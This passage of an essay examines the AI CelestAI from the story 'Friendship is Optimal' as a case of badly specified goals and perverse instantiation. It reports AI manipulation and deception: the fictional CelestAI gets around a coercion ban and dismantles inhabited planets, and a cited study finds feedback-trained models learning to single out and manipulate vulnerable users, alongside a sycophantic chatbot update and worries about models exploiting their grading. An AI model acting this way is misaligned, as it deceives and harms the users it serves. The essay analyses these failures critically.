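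The argument also couldn't have informed Síofra's consent, because only the pony who wakes up after the upload can check whether she remembers Síofra's life. When Síofra walked past the plastic Pinkie Pie, she could at most have asked people who had already emigrated, and they would have said they felt like themselves whether or not they had survived.

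## Whether CelestAI is a case of a badly specified goal

Hanna had to settle those definitions before CelestAI met any players, and they had to work in situations she had never imagined. She faced the value specification problem, which is the difficulty of stating a goal so that pursuing it produces the intended result. The problem rarely arises between people, because someone who takes an instruction usually shares most of the assumptions of the person giving it. A babysitter who has promised to keep the children quiet knows not to give them sleeping pills, but an optimizer with the same goal would rate the pills highly unless somebody had written those assumptions in.

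Yudkowsky argued in *Fake Utility Functions* that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function, and that people who try will have to keep adding patches forever, "because the system doesn't contain the source of the instructions". Hanna's limits on CelestAI look a lot like such patches. She rules out coercion, but CelestAI gets around the rule by getting Lars drunk.

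### The machine that makes people smile

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named one form of this failure "perverse instantiation", in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In his example, a machine with the goal of making us smile paralyses human facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they make happiness the goal instead, it implants electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres. The machine may understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal doesn't include doing what the programmers meant.

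The smiles go back to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build what they had learned into stronger machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied in "Magical Categories" (2008) that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this silly, since a superintelligence could surely tell a picture from a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but thought this didn't answer his objection. Photographs of happy people are also examples of a certain curved shape. If the training never separates the two, the machine may end up valuing the shape, and recognising the difference won't make it value happiness instead.

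Iceman's rival AI, which causes the smile plague, falls between these two versions. Its smiles are on living faces, as in Bostrom's example, though Iceman published the scene two years before Bostrom's book. According to TV Tropes, preventing this sort of accident is one of Hanna's main reasons for making CelestAI. Compared with a plague that freezes people's faces, CelestAI's goal looks very carefully worded, but whether it is depends on which words of the goal one examines.

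### Ponies and friendship

CelestAI's goal includes ponies because Hasbro wanted a pony game. The executive who pitches it to Hofvarpnir thinks players might enjoy the novelty of a game that isn't mainly about killing. That is a reasonable case for a product, but nobody in the story argues that people ought to be ponies. If Hasbro had ordered a different game, CelestAI might have given the last humans a different form. TV Tropes blames Hanna's tunnel vision, because she was rich enough to develop any AI she thought the world needed but built one limited to friendship and ponies.

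CelestAI follows this part of its goal literally, but whether the result is a perverse instantiation depends on what Hanna intended, because Bostrom defines the term by the programmers' intentions. If Hanna only meant that customers should play as ponies for an evening, then permanently turning the whole species into ponies satisfies her criterion but violates her intention. But there are hints in the story that she foresaw most of what would happen and preferred it to the alternatives. In that case, she knowingly accepted the ponies, and CelestAI has violated only the intentions of the people at Hasbro, who presumably wanted to keep their customers.

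Admirers of CelestAI tend to want the clause "through friendship and ponies" removed from its goal. In one half-joking exchange on LessWrong, a commenter insisted that the phrase was only a loose summary of the goal and that CelestAI would let people stay human if they liked. Another replied that humans are better off as ponies. The first commenter described a more permissive CelestAI than the one Iceman wrote.

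Friendship is a better thing to build into a goal, since most people want it anyway. But the friends CelestAI supplies include companions it has designed to suit the emigrant. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, warns that a flattering chatbot that never causes you any grief doesn't prepare you for friendship with people. Part of this worry disappears in Equestria, because Limeade has a mind and a boyfriend of her own, and an emigrant who never again meets a difficult stranger doesn't need to be prepared for one. Even with the rest of the worry, it would be odd to say that CelestAI had violated Hanna's intention, since she asked for friendship and it provides something that most people inside would call friendship.

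### Who counts as human

Hanna's fixed definition of "human" does far more damage. TV Tropes infers that the definition depends on having a brain built much like ours, since CelestAI invites six-limbed aliens from a distant galaxy to emigrate. Other intelligent species don't meet the definition, and CelestAI takes their planets apart for computing material.

It does this without malice. A civilisation outside the definition adds nothing to CelestAI's score, however well or badly its inhabitants live. Turning their planet into computers that run Equestria slightly faster adds something, and any gain is enough reason to do it. The same calculation applies on Earth, where CelestAI waits for the last human to die and then destroys all remaining life.

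The six-limbed aliens are a strange case but hardly a perverse one. CelestAI applied the definition further than Hanna had probably imagined, and the aliens got the same paradise as everyone else. The species it destroys are a clearer failure, though they also differ from Bostrom's example of the smiles, because CelestAI dismantles inhabited planets for supplies rather than to satisfy anyone's values in a twisted way. Bostrom had a separate term for this, infrastructure profusion, in which a system turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal and ruins everything else of value as a side effect. According to TV Tropes, Hanna simply forgot to consider it when she wrote the limits. The goal is badly specified here because something is missing from it.

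### Values, read well up to a point

CelestAI handles "values" much better than Bostrom's machine does. It could put electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres, but instead it gives Síofra back her sense of smell. This is partly because Hanna didn't try to write down what people value. Her goal directs CelestAI to look for the answer in each person's mind, which gets around the objection in *Fake Utility Functions*. Hanna never had to compress morality into a formula because its complexity stays in people's minds, which CelestAI reads with great skill.

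But plenty of people value things outside themselves, such as whales and old forests, and many would be appalled to learn that someone had ground up an inhabited planet on their behalf. If CelestAI actually satisfied those values, the aliens would have some protection. They evidently have none. Either such concerns weigh very little against the gains from more computing power, or CelestAI counts them as satisfied so long as the emigrants never find out. In the second case, CelestAI would be treating these concerns as a matter of what people believe, as it may treat Hanna's wish not to have failed. According to TV Tropes, probably nobody inside will ever realise what is happening.

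If CelestAI does count them that way, this is the only place where "values" comes close to a perverse instantiation, because the criterion is satisfied even though what people cared about is gone.

### What Chatoyance shows of this

Chatoyance gives her CelestAI the same goal in nearly the same words, and most of her tenth chapter is about the ponies and CelestAI's skilful reading of values. The definition of "human" never comes up there. Nobody mentions aliens, and Lavender has no reason to think about them during the events of the chapter, which include her first kiss and her first cider.

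The chapter does hint at the problem once, before Lavender wakes. Kilometres beneath Europe, silvery roots find minerals and carve through stone, feeding billions of nodes of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Generators go deeper still, to the heat and "where the 'food' was". On the surface, Celestial Gardeners sells its compost. Anyone who has read Iceman's ending knows what the roots will eventually do to the gardens, but other readers could easily see them only as impressive infrastructure. Chatoyance mostly leaves the goal's worst fault out of view in this chapter, which makes CelestAI much easier to love. How her other chapters treat life outside the definition is unknown.

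### Utopia or horror

Readers disagreed about Chatoyance's version, much as *MLP* reports they did about the setting as a whole. One of Chatoyance's early commenters wrote that her CelestAI "continues to terrify", while another declared their values "well and truly satisfied".

The best case for calling the outcome a utopia rests on comparing it with the alternatives. A LessWrong commenter said they could live with CelestAI, and that it wasn't obvious the most likely outcome of building powerful AI would be as good. The Eldraeverse reader likewise took the story as an example of getting only the tiniest bit wrong. The emigrants' lives are also much better than a smile plague or ordinary human mortality. They have perfect health and don't age, and according to TV Tropes most show no sign of boredom after hundreds of millions of years, though CelestAI can edit boredom out of those who ask.

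The best case for horror is that CelestAI kills intelligent species whose values it ignores because they fall outside its definition of human, which would be true even if every emigrant were happy. If Hanna had thought to add a rule protecting those species, humanity could have had almost exactly the same paradise without the killing. Suppose that one planet in a million has such life. Leaving those planets alone would reduce CelestAI's planetary material by about a millionth, and it already has plenty to run Equestria adequately.

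Both arguments can be right because they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to emigrate might reasonably say yes. But the horror reading is stronger as a judgement of the goal, since almost any goal would be better than a smile plague.

Some fans have done more than approve of CelestAI. At a pony convention near Seattle in 2023, one presented a language model they had fine-tuned to talk like CelestAI because they wanted it in their life. It did reasonably well as long as the conversation stayed on ponies.

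### Iceman's doubts and the evidence since

That chatbot talked like CelestAI but worked differently, and Iceman came to think that how it worked was what mattered. In November 2023 Iceman argued that no existing system resembles CelestAI, because none maximizes a utility function. This is a fair point about language models. CelestAI scores its options against a written goal each time it acts, whereas a language model has no goal written into its program. It first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it so that answers which earned high ratings become more likely.

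Training a model on user ratings can still teach it to manipulate people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fairly small language models trained on approval from simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. In one case, a model urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

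An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour identifying susceptible users and manipulating only them. Suppose an honest answer gets a rating of 7 from any user, while a manipulative one gets 10 from a susceptible user and 2 from anyone else. If two users in a hundred are susceptible, honesty with everyone totals 700 points, manipulating everyone totals 216, and manipulating only the susceptible two totals 706. Training can therefore push a model to find vulnerable users even if nobody writes that goal into its utility function. CelestAI's tailored pitches, which use gentleness with Síofra and alcohol with Lars, come from the same kind of calculation.

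A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged their worst impulses. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. This resembles the smile machine more than it does CelestAI. A thumbs-up, like a smile, is an outward sign that usually accompanies being helped, and CelestAI looks past such signs, as when it sends Síofra to bed although she would rather keep playing. OpenAI could also withdraw its model, which nobody in Iceman's story manages to do with CelestAI.

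These cases leave Iceman's argument true but less reassuring than it sounds. The simulated users were easier to fool than many real ones, and neither case involved a system with anything like CelestAI's reach or its plans for the galaxy. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, thinks that gap could close quickly. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as *Forbes Australia* (November 2026) reported in "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

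A model that learns its aims from grading can meet the criteria while violating its designers' intentions, which is close to Bostrom's definition. This is harder to fix than CelestAI's case because the model has no written definition for a colleague to check. CelestAI pursues the goal Hanna wrote, so a careful colleague who read her definition of "human" might have asked about aliens before she switched CelestAI on.
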